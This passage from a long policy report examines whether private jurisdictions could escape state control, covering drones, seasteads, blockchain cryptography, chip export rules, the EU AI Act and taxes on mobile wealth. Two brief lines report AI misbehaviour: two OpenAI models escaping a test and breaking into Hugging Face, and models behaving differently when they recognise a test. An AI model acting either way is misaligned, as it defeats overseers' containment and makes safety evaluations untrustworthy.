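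The strikes have a weak legal basis even though a government ordered them. Under human rights law, police may deliberately kill someone only when nothing else would protect a life. The rules of war are looser, so the strikes' legality depends largely on whether the fighting counts as an armed conflict. In 2025 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, judged that most of the strikes were "likely unlawful", according to UNOG Newsroom's *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Oral update*. Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework.

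A private zone that copied this campaign would be in a much worse position. Vectus has a contract with Haiti's government and a license from the US State Department, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. An operator who killed suspected gang members without the host government's permission could face murder charges. A small zone would also struggle to pay for such a force, since the contractors alone are almost as numerous as Próspera's 255 residents. Drones are useful for destroying things, but a zone being extorted by gangs mostly needs people to guard its roads, shops and workers every day.

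### People who claimed new territory

A few founders have tried to escape states altogether by building at sea, where they hoped nobody would have authority. Giorgio Rosa, an Italian engineer, built a platform of about 400 square meters in the Adriatic, just outside the six nautical miles of territorial waters that Italy then claimed. In 1968 he declared it independent as the Republic of Rose Island, with its own stamps and Esperanto as its language. Less than two months later, Italian police took it over without a fight. In February 1969 the navy blew up the supports, and a storm finished the demolition.

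In January 1972, a group led by Michael Oliver, a property developer from Nevada, declared the Republic of Minerva on the Minerva Reefs in the South Pacific. The reefs lay mostly under water at high tide, so the group had piled sand on them. That June, the king of Tonga sent an expedition that included soldiers, convict laborers and a brass band, and it took down the republic's flag. Neighboring governments accepted Tonga's claim a few months later. Tonga had fewer than 100,000 people and little military power, but nobody was living on the reefs to resist. When some of the founders' associates tried again in 1982, Tongan troops removed them after about three weeks.

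The Thai navy removed a floating cabin with even less effort. In early 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American bitcoin investor, and his Thai partner, Supranee Thepdet, moved into the cabin, about 12 nautical miles off Phuket. Ocean Builders, the company behind it, denied trying to found a country, but Thai officials accused the couple of violating the country's sovereignty, a crime that can carry the death penalty, and revoked Elwartowski's visa. The couple had fled by the time the navy reached the cabin in April and towed it ashore.

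Sealand has lasted much longer. Roy Bates, a former British army officer, occupied an abandoned wartime fort off the Suffolk coast and declared it a principality in 1967. After his son fired warning shots at workmen on a nearby buoy, an English court ruled in 1968 that it had no jurisdiction, because the fort stood outside Britain's territorial waters, which then extended three miles. In 1978 a former business partner sent armed men to seize the fort, and Bates took it back with a few friends and a helicopter. Britain extended its territorial waters to 12 miles in 1987, which put Sealand inside them, but it has never evicted the family.

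The guns probably helped Sealand, since removing the family by force would have risked lives, but Britain also had little to gain from doing so. The fort is about the size of two tennis courts, has hardly any permanent residents, and costs the treasury no noticeable tax revenue. Its one serious business, a data-hosting company called HavenCo, failed without a raid. When a generator caught fire in 2006, a British rescue helicopter took the injured caretaker to a hospital in Ipswich. A zone that used AI to attract thousands of companies would give its host state a much stronger reason to intervene.

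The legal gap that Rosa relied on has also closed. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives coastal states the sole right to authorize artificial islands within 200 nautical miles of shore. Farther out, no state may claim the sea as its territory, and an artificial platform has no territorial waters of its own.

### Do drones favor small defenders?

Supporters of small jurisdictions could argue that these founders lived too early. An attack drone can cost a few hundred dollars and destroy a vehicle worth millions. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but used missiles and unmanned boats to drive much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from its coast. AI can guide a drone for the last part of its flight when jamming cuts off the pilot, and might let one person control dozens. A few hundred residents could then make a raid dangerous without an army.

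A small defender doesn't need to win such a fight if it can make the attacker lose more than it expects to gain. Sealand managed that with a few guns, so the argument is reasonable for raids. But Ukraine has tens of millions of people, rich allies and enormous drone production, and Russia, which uses drones on a similar scale, has kept fighting.

A state can buy the same drones as a zone, and more of them. A model that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War suggests how much numbers can matter. Let *Z* be the zone's drones and *H* the host's, and let *z* and *h* measure how quickly one drone on each side destroys enemy drones. If every drone can pick its own target, then

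d*H*/d*t* = −*zZ* and d*Z*/d*t* = −*hH*

The two sides are evenly matched when

*zZ*² = *hH*²

Suppose the zone has 100 drones and the host has 1,000 of the same quality. The host wins with about 995 left. To draw, each of the zone's drones would have to be 100 times as effective as each of the host's. If the terrain forced the drones to meet one at a time, the zone's would need to be ten times as effective. Real battles follow the model only loosely. A defender in prepared positions has an advantage, but military planners traditionally put it at only about three to one.

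The zone would also have to get its weapons legally. US law bars Americans from exporting weapons or providing military services to foreign clients without State Department approval, as Senator Markey's office pointed out in a letter about Haiti. The US State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023) accused Marc Baier of providing defense services to the United Arab Emirates without authorization. If a recognized state's suppliers need permission, a private zone's suppliers can expect at least as much trouble. Export controls are weaker against cheap drones, since a determined buyer can assemble them from ordinary parts. But the host can still make it a crime to possess explosives to arm them, and many countries forbid private companies from jamming other people's drones.

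More importantly, the host can apply pressure at the border without sending anyone in. In 1962 France wanted Monaco to tax French citizens who had moved there, so it set up customs checks on the roads into the principality. Monaco is a real state with its own police, but it gave in the following year. Qatar held out when Saudi Arabia and three other countries cut off trade and travel in 2017, but it had more than two million people, huge gas revenues, its own port and airport, and help from Turkey and Iran.

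Technology could protect a zone from some of this pressure, such as a power cut. If 100 households each use 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day, batteries that store a day's supply would cost about $400,000 at $400 per kilowatt-hour, and solar panels could recharge them. But the zone couldn't issue the visas its foreign residents need to cross the host's territory, or make the host's banks process its payments. Most of the guards, and the cooks and builders who commute from nearby towns, would stay home if the host threatened to fine them.

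Fighting back would also destroy what the zone was trying to protect. When armed police closed one of Próspera's buildings in 2024, the company behind it could say the state had violated its rights as an investor. If the company's drones had injured the police, Honduras could have called it an armed rebellion, and banks, insurers and families would probably have left. A force strong enough to worry the host state could also threaten the zone's residents.

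### Blockchains and broken codes

A jurisdiction that runs most of its administration on software can lose control of its records, gates and pumps to a hacker. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other essential services, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also argued that AI was giving defenders new ways to repair old weaknesses, Insurance Journal reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). A new zone has fewer old systems to repair than a city, so its small size may help in this respect.

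Supporters of network states want to keep money, membership and land titles on blockchains, which adds a risk of its own. A blockchain recognizes an owner by a pair of keys. The owner signs a transfer with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In Bitcoin, the private key is a very large number *d*, and the public key is

*Q* = *dG*

where *G* is a fixed point on an elliptic curve and *dG* means adding *G* to itself *d* times by a special rule. Computing *Q* from *d* takes a fraction of a second. The best published method for an ordinary computer to work backwards from *Q* to *d* takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need roughly ten trillion years. If someone found a method that took 2⁶⁴ steps, the same machine would need about 18 seconds, and its owner could then sign away other people's property.

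On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes the weaknesses as mathematical and says they pose no immediate threat to the public. The US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they will move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027. Johnson (2026) reads this as strong evidence that no general collapse is imminent.

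The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't reveal whether elliptic curves are among the weakened systems. So the public can't tell whether Bitcoin's elliptic-curve signatures have become less safe. A sensible registry would start replacing these signatures anyway. The cryptographer Matthew Green (quoted in Willison 2026) argued in July that AI had become good at breaking codes at a convenient time, because the move to post-quantum systems was already under way.

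Replacement signature methods can fail too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. No working system depended on HAWK, but a jurisdiction that had built its land registry around it would have had to rebuild the registry. It is safer to design a registry so that its signature method can be changed.

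A broken signature method would do more harm to digital money than to land titles. No court can order the bitcoin network to reverse a forged transfer. If a thief forges the transfer of a house, the owner still lives there, and the operator could freeze the registry, restore a copy from before the attack, check everyone's identity and issue new keys. That might take a few days with 250 residents who know each other. It would be much harder for a network state with thousands of members in many countries, especially if it knew some of them only by their keys.

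Upgrading is also easier for a small registry than for Bitcoin. A signature under one of the new US standards is 2,420 bytes, compared with about 70 for a typical Bitcoin signature. The difference would hardly matter to a zone that records 500 property sales a year, but Bitcoin handles hundreds of thousands of transactions a day. Bitcoin's users also have to agree on any change, and people who have lost their keys can't move their coins to a safer system.

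Doubt about the cryptography can hurt a jurisdiction even if nobody breaks it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that official warnings that week contradicted each other and unsettled markets. The Rupture Brief reported that bitcoin fell from about $59,600 to about $43,200 in four days. That fall would have cut the value of Bhutan's pledge of up to 10,000 bitcoin to Gelephu by as much as $164 million.

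Most thieves don't need to break the cryptography. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by tampering with the software its staff used to approve transfers. The signatures were valid, but the staff had been tricked into signing the wrong transaction. Post-quantum cryptography would not have prevented this. No cryptography can keep a family in its house if the host state's police give the house to somebody else, even if the blockchain still lists the family as the owner.

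## Can states enforce AI rules against companies that move away?

An AI company can move its head office in a few weeks, but states can usually still reach its chips, founders or customers. They have the most control over companies that train the most capable models, because training takes an enormous site full of chips that very few companies can make. It is much harder to control someone who downloads a finished model and runs it on a few servers abroad.

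### What an AI developer needs

A chokepoint is a supplier, market, payment channel or person through which a state can enforce a rule beyond its borders. The table lists the main ones for an AI developer.

| Need | Chokepoint | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and ASML alone sells the machines that print the finest circuits | The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands |
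| Data center | Land, building permits and customs | The host state |
| Power | A grid connection, or turbines and fuel | The host state and the turbine makers' home countries |
| Staff | Visas, passports and bans on leaving | The host state and the workers' home countries |
| Capital | Investors and banks | Mainly the United States, and China for Chinese investors |
| Customers | Market access, app stores and card payments | The United States, the European Union and China |

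The United States has the most control over chips. Under its "foreign direct product rule", it claims authority even over chips made in foreign factories if they were made using American technology. A developer could buy AI chips from China's Huawei instead, but it would then depend on the Chinese government rather than the American one.

States can also restrict the work their people do for companies abroad. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and permanent residents from helping China's most advanced chip plants without a license, and many American engineers there quit within days.

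Power is the hardest of these needs to meet in a small place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) estimated in September that the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 946 megawatts for its computers. On Roatán, the local utility's propane plant was built to generate about 28 megawatts for the whole island. Running Colossus 2's computers would take about 34 such plants, not counting cooling.

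If the island could spare 10 megawatts for a zone, and a server with eight chips draws 15 kilowatts, the zone could run about 670 servers, or 5,300 chips. That is plenty for running existing models, but the largest sites have hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion to $60 billion, more than Honduras produces in a year. Few investors would build a site that expensive on land whose legal status depends on the next Supreme Court.

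Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that even in rich countries, limits on power and cooling are pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers. A developer could try to link many small zones in the same way, but it would need fast cables between them and a host state's permission for each zone.

### The American rule on rented chips

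The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but for years a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's chips could still rent them in Malaysia or Singapore. The rules allowed this because the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had concluded in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

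BIS narrowed that gap on November 19, 2026. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance". A chip's score is roughly

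score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is then about 760 of these chips, or 95 servers, which would draw about 1.4 megawatts at 15 kilowatts per server. Even a fairly small data center in a private zone could exceed the threshold.

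The rule covers several workarounds. BIS counts linked data centers together, so a company can't avoid the rule by splitting its chips among several buildings. It also looks at where the customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Chinese developer can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Próspera. A data center that buys chips for other customers needs a license if it later rents them to a Chinese company.

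The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, mostly because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on. Honduras isn't on the list, so a zone there could still buy chips for most customers. But BIS filed the rule only three days before it took effect, and it could add Honduras just as quickly, long before a zone's data center had paid for itself. BIS can also blacklist a single company or address, as it did with eight addresses in Hong Kong in 2024.

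Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, unnamed sources told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). That would be a serious delay, but Moonshot would still be releasing models. This is a forecast, and the company has an interest in how people see the rule.

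Its rival Z.AI had already fallen behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing "distillation" (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The Business Times reported that the chip rule could push Z.AI's next flagship model into 2027. Z.AI has released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size, so better methods can make up for some of the missing chips.

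Smuggling weakens the controls too. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) cites a White House official who said that Moonshot had obtained servers with banned Nvidia chips and used such chips in Thailand. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that black-market prices for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips reached $2.8 million in November. Buyers were evidently still finding chips, but at a high price.

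BIS has few inspectors abroad, so it relies on suppliers for much of the checking. Nvidia plans to make smaller foreign cloud companies use software that verifies where their chips are, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. If other governments asked for the same information, a company that moved its chips to an unapproved zone would find it hard to hide them.

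These export controls are meant to hold back a rival power, and the United States has never used them to stop an American company from escaping safety rules. It has also loosened them for China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The United States could cut off a zone with lax rules, but it might not want to if the zone's companies were American and profitable.

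### The European rule on customers

The European Union has little control over chips, apart from ASML's machines, but it has about 450 million potential customers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and to foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU. If a Spanish employer pays a company in Próspera to rank job applicants with AI, the company has to follow the act even if it has no office or server in Europe.

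Most foreign providers of general-purpose models must also appoint a representative in the EU, who has to keep the technical documents and answer regulators' questions.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can demand documents, test a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €100 million could therefore be fined up to 15% of its sales.

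The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But its model evaluation unit had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The office also depends on companies for much of what it knows. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese outlet Yicai.

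If a provider has no money or staff in Europe, the Commission may never collect a fine. It can still keep the provider's product off the European market. That is a strong threat to a company that wants European banks or hospitals as customers, but a company that sells only outside Europe can ignore it.

Moving abroad does help companies avoid some copyright claims. Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London for training a model on its photographs. In 2025 Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Japan and Singapore have copyright exceptions that allow much of this training, so developers have a good legal reason to train there. The EU has tried to remove this advantage by requiring providers that sell models in Europe to respect European copyright rules wherever the models were trained.

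### HavenCo on Sealand

HavenCo tried to escape internet regulation by putting its servers on Sealand, a North Sea fort whose occupants Britain never removed. A group of young programmers and entrepreneurs founded the company in 2000. Sealand had no copyright law, and HavenCo promised to host almost anything except child pornography, spam and hacking.

The company never had more than about a dozen customers, and most of them were online casinos. The fast cable the founders had promised never arrived. After a bankruptcy cut off the company's main internet supplier, the servers relied on a satellite link about as fast as two telephone modems. Ryan Lackey, one of the founders, wanted to add a service that streamed films without permission, but the Bates family, who ruled Sealand, refused because they feared trouble with other governments. Lackey left in 2002, the family took over the business,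 and the company's website disappeared in 2008.

So HavenCo was subject to one family's wishes instead of British law. It also offered customers less protection than it seemed to, because a casino's owners, for example, were still subject to the law where they lived and needed banks to process bets. James Grimmelmann, a law professor who wrote a history of the company, found that few businesses wanted its service. An AI company in a similar place would have the same problems with its host and customers, and would need far more electricity.

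### Manus in Singapore

The founders of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, started it in Beijing and announced in July 2025 that they had moved its office to Singapore. According to *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* (Gordon, 2026), the move may have helped Manus satisfy American investment rules and get Nvidia's chips. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus for a reported $2 billion and that Manus would close its operations in China.

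China began reviewing Meta's deal to buy Manus in January, arguing that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March, officials called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cited Reuters. The Online Citizen's *China blocks Meta’s US$2B Manus acquisition amid intensifying AI rivalry* (2026) reported that both men had been living in Singapore and had moved much of their wealth there. On April 27, China's economic planning agency prohibited the sale and ordered the companies to cancel it.

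It wasn't obvious how anyone could reverse the deal, because Meta had already absorbed Manus's staff and Chinese investors had already been paid. But in August Manus said it would separate from Meta and delete some users' data, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by September the original founders were running Manus as an independent company again.

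Manus did not have to move back to China. *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026), a column in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, reports that the company still had more than a hundred employees in Singapore in December 2026. China had lifted the founders' travel bans, and investors including the Chinese company Tencent had put in more than $500 million. But Manus was also developing products for the Chinese market and hiring researchers in Beijing again. China had prevented Manus from becoming an American company, and Manus now had new reasons to stay on good terms with the Chinese government.

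China could do this without any power over Singapore's company register because it had power over the two founders. They might have saved the deal by refusing to go to Beijing, but they would have risked never going home. Gordon suggests that other Chinese founders may now start their companies abroad, before they have any Chinese technology for officials to protect. Chinese officials would find such companies harder to stop.

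China also wants clearer legal powers. By July it was considering export controls that would cover foreign takeovers of technology startups, according to *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (Yang, 2026). In October its commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, described in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on servers abroad, but foreigners could still use the model through a website or app. A zone's residents could therefore chat with the model, but the zone couldn't legally get its own copy unless the developer had already published it, because the draft exempts technology that is already public.

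### Data embassies and competing states

A data embassy is a data center in one country where another country's law applies to the data. Estonia opened the first in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working if Estonia were attacked or occupied. Luxembourg agreed to treat the data center much like an embassy, so its police can't enter without Estonia's consent.

Saudi Arabia wants to make a business of hosting data centers and data under foreign law. Its draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, describes three kinds of hub. In a "private" hub, a foreign government runs its own data center under its own law. In an "extended" hub, a company runs the data center under a foreign country's law. In a "virtual" hub, an ordinary Saudi provider hosts customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the Saudi government has approved, and Saudi authorities help that state's courts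 enforce their orders.

This could weaken enforcement if a company could choose the law of a country with hardly any AI rules. But in each kind of hub, a recognized state has authority over the data, and Saudi Arabia decides which states qualify. A private jurisdiction would need its host state to sign such an agreement on its behalf. The Saudi government would also keep physical control of the building and its power supply.

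Competition between ordinary states is probably a bigger problem for enforcement than private zones are. Gulf monarchies, unlike any private zone, have the cheap energy and money to build data centers as large as Colossus 2. If several rich countries promised AI companies few rules, a government that wanted strict ones might weaken them to keep the companies at home, even if none actually moved. Companies that did move would still need chips, however, so the United States could attach conditions to the sale.

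### Special compute zones

A state can also use zones to gain control over AI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has proposed special compute zones where the American government would approve data centers and power plants quickly. In return, companies would protect their models better against theft. A company would get the speed it might hope to find abroad, and the government would have the data center on its own territory.

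In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers and attached security duties to the leases. President Trump replaced the order that July with one that focused on faster permits. Britain has created "AI Growth Zones" with quicker planning decisions and help getting electricity. Governments seem to find it easier to relax building rules than to keep security duties, especially when competing for investment.

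### Data centers at sea

In 2023 an art project called Del Complex announced a floating data center with 10,000 Nvidia chips that would operate in international waters, beyond the reach of AI regulation. Quite a few people took the announcement seriously.

The law of the sea gives companies few ways to escape state control by moving offshore. Coastal states control artificial islands and commercial installations within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. Beyond that, a ship is subject to the country whose flag it flies. A ship with no flag has less protection, because any country's navy may board it to check its nationality.

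A floating data center also needs power and an internet connection. The engines of the largest cruise ships generate roughly 70 to 100 megawatts per ship, so it would take about a dozen of these ships to power a data center the size of Colossus 2. An undersea cable has to come ashore in some country, whose government can refuse permission. Satellite links avoid the cable, but the satellite company needs government licenses too.

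### Data centers in orbit

A data center in orbit could have constant sunlight and would have no neighbors who might object to it. In November 2025 the American company Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. But powering an orbital site the size of Colossus 2 would take roughly 2.6 square kilometers of solar panels, assuming they turned 27% of the sunlight into electricity.

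The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also gives states control over what companies do in orbit. The country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it. States are responsible for what their companies do in space and must authorize and supervise it. If a company from Próspera launched an orbital data center from Florida, the United States would be a launching state and could be liable for damage, so it would have a good reason to inspect the data center before launch. The company would also need a state to register its radio frequencies.

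A satellite would be harder to raid than a building, and a country with lax supervision could give the satellite's operator a lot of freedom. But the operator would still depend on that country and on the few companies that can launch heavy satellites.

### Flags of convenience

Shipping has had this problem for about a century. Owners avoid high taxes and strict labor rules by registering their ships in countries with easier terms, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register about 45% of the world's shipping capacity, although most of the owners live elsewhere.

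Other countries responded by inspecting the ships that came to them. Since 1982 European port authorities have shared inspection results under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner repairs it and ban one that repeatedly fails. They check ships from badly performing registers more often, which gives shipowners a reason to choose a better one. In recent years roughly one in 25 inspections has led to a detention.

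Under the EU AI Act, an AI company in a private zone has to satisfy the AI Office if it wants European customers, much as a Liberian ship has to satisfy Dutch inspectors if it wants to unload in Rotterdam. Shared inspections could help small countries with AI too, similar to how Singapore's licenses help Gelephu.

But an AI model is harder to inspect than a ship's lifeboats, because it may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Models also don't have to pass through anything like a port, where states can inspect ships. Even in shipping, owners who don't care about access to respectable ports can evade the rules. Those who run the "shadow fleet" of old tankers carrying Russian and Iranian oil use false flags and obscure insurers, and sell to buyers who don't ask questions. An AI provider that served mainly criminals could use similar methods without the expense of buying and running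 ships.

### Cheaper training and downloadable models

Enforcement will get harder even if no company moves, partly because training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.6 million four years later, even if chips got no cheaper.

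Laws that use computing power to decide which models are dangerous become less effective as training becomes more efficient. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If the number of calculations needed to match a given model halves every eight months, then after four years developers could match a model at that threshold with about 1.6 × 10²³ calculations, and the presumption would not apply to the new model. The European Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, but only if it knew the model existed.

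The other trend is the spread of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A model with 750 billion weights takes up about 750 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which would fit on a portable drive or download in about 100 minutes over a fast connection. Once thousands of people have copies, no government can recall them.

Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Chinese open-weight models were already spreading abroad by July 2026 and that Americans were debating whether to ban them. A ban would probably stop most large American companies from using the models, but it would have little effect on a zone in another country. The United States has also given up its export control on model weights, which was part of the rule it withdrew in 2025 and never covered open weights. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule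 formally removed the control.

A state can still influence which model weights become public, because it can find and regulate a developer with a large data center. It could require tests before release or ban the release of models that help people make biological weapons. But this works only if every country with leading developers adopts such rules.

### Training, running and using AI

For at least the next several years, states can probably prevent a company from training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) in a small private jurisdiction. The United States could do this almost alone by withholding chips, and a host state could do it by refusing a power connection, without either having to send police. The EU can't stop training elsewhere, but it can make the finished model less profitable. A company that wants to escape one government and stay at the frontier has to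 move to another country with a lot of electricity and money, and that country's government will also want a say in what the company builds.

Running an existing model is much harder to prevent. Suppose a server can write 2,000 words a second and one heavy user's agents need 500,000 words a day. A server running all day could supply about 345 such users, and 95 servers could supply nearly 33,000. A zone could power that many servers with 1.4 megawatts and house them in an ordinary warehouse. States can still cut such a business off from banks, app stores and large corporate customers. But they need the host state's help against a fraud ring that buys scam messages from it and pays in cryptocurrency. This is one reason a host's cooperation on crime may matter more than its AI law.

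When an AI company moves away, most of its users stay behind, and their own states can still punish them for what they do with AI. But states can't easily tell who is using which model. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked Italian users and made changes to get its service approved again within a month. Many Italians used VPNs to get around the block. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a home computer doesn't need a VPN, so for private use, states will mostly have to punish crimes such as fraud or attacks after they happen.

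## What would easier exit do to taxes and to those who stay?

Few rich people move to escape taxes today, and the states they leave usually lose only a small share of their revenue. AI could change this by shifting income from wages to capital, since people who live on capital can move more easily. Moving to a private jurisdiction could help people avoid taxes on their income and spending, but it would help much less with taxes on land, on sales to customers elsewhere or on the profits of many large companies.

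### Who moves today

In 2004 New Jersey raised its income tax on top earners by 2.6 percentage points, to 8.97%. Young and Varner (2011), in *Millionaire Migration and State Taxation of Top Incomes*, used state tax records to compare people subject to the new rate with slightly lower earners who were not, before and after the change. For each extra point of tax, New Jersey generally lost fewer than one in a thousand of its top earners. People of retirement age responded more. But moving to New York City, the nearest big city, would not have lowered their tax rate, because the top rate there was 10.5% (Young 2026, *Millionaire Migration and the Taxation of Top Incomes*).

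A 2016 national study followed every American who earned $1 million or more in any year from 1999 to 2011. It found little tax flight, all of it to Florida, as McDonald Hopkins' *Data shows that taxes have minimal significance on high earners’ intra-state migration* reports. Texas has no income tax either, so Florida's beaches may explain some of the moves. Most of the people in the study were lawyers, doctors and managers who earned that much for only a few years, and they were reluctant to leave their clients and colleagues at the peak of their careers.

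In 2017 a federal reform limited how much state tax Americans could deduct from their federal taxable income, which made living in a high-tax state more expensive. *Taxing the Rich*, by Young and Lurie, found that this had little effect on where millionaires lived. But it identified a small "anomic elite" who have few ties to any place and move often.

Moving abroad is a bigger step. *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024) studied it in Sweden and Denmark. After Sweden abolished its wealth tax in 2007, the rate at which wealthy people left fell by about 30% relative to people who had never paid the tax, though very few had been leaving before. Raising a wealth tax by one percentage point would reduce the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run.

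Stars who already work abroad respond much more to taxes than those in their home country. Henrik Kleven, Camille Landais and Emmanuel Saez studied footballers in 14 European countries before and after a 1995 court ruling that let players move freely within the EU. They found that a tax cut that lets players keep 10% more of their pay, such as a cut from 50% to 45%, raises the number of foreign players by about 10% but the number of home players by only 1.5%. Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva found that, among the top 1% of inventors, a cut of the same size attracts about 10% more foreign inventors but keeps only 0.3% more domestic ones.

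A private jurisdiction would therefore find it easier to attract people who have already left their home country than to persuade a surgeon in Stuttgart to move. If AI shifted more income from work to capital, more people would be mobile, and studies of today's millionaires, who mostly work, would underestimate how many would leave.

### Six billionaires and $27 billion

The number of people who leave can be a poor guide to how much money leaves. In 2026 Californians voted on a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of billionaires. It would have applied to anyone who lived in the state at the start of the year, so that nobody could avoid it by leaving during the campaign, though the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge. By March, news reports had identified six of California's 214 billionaires who left before the cutoff. Those six would have paid $27 billion, according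 to *Only 6 billionaires left California over its proposed wealth tax* (Munis, 2026), which implies that they owned about $540 billion.

Researchers disagreed about how much California's proposed tax on billionaires would raise. Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimated about $100 billion in *California Billionaires*. Saez had given the campaign for the tax unpaid advice on its design. Researchers at the Hoover Institution, a free-market think tank at Stanford, estimated about $40 billion because so many billionaires had already left. They also calculated that the state would lose money overall in most scenarios, since it would no longer collect income tax from those people. Voters rejected the tax in November (ABC News, *California's Prop 40 'billionaires' tax' measure is rejected, AP projects*, 2026), so neither estimate will be tested.

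California's ordinary taxes depend little on billionaires. Boll and colleagues estimate that billionaires pay about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax, or 2.4% of the tax's revenue. They pay little because they rarely sell their shares and the tax does not cover gains on shares they keep. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, owed no California income tax on their stakes in its parent company in 2019, 2020 and 2023. Taxing wages heavily and wealth lightly reduces what a state loses when a billionaire moves away, but makes its revenue more vulnerable if AI shifts income from wages to wealth.

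### What AI would do to the tax base

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, ask how a government could raise money if AI did most of the work. They start with a standard model of production:

*Y* = *AK*^α *L*^(1−α)

Here *Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and computers, *L* is labor and *A* is productivity. Capital's owners receive a share α of all income, and workers receive the remaining 1 − α. A tax on labor can never raise more than the workers' share. In practice it raises less, because people work less when they keep less of their pay. If ε measures how strongly they respond, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

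*R* / *Y* = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

The table shows the result for ε = 0.5.

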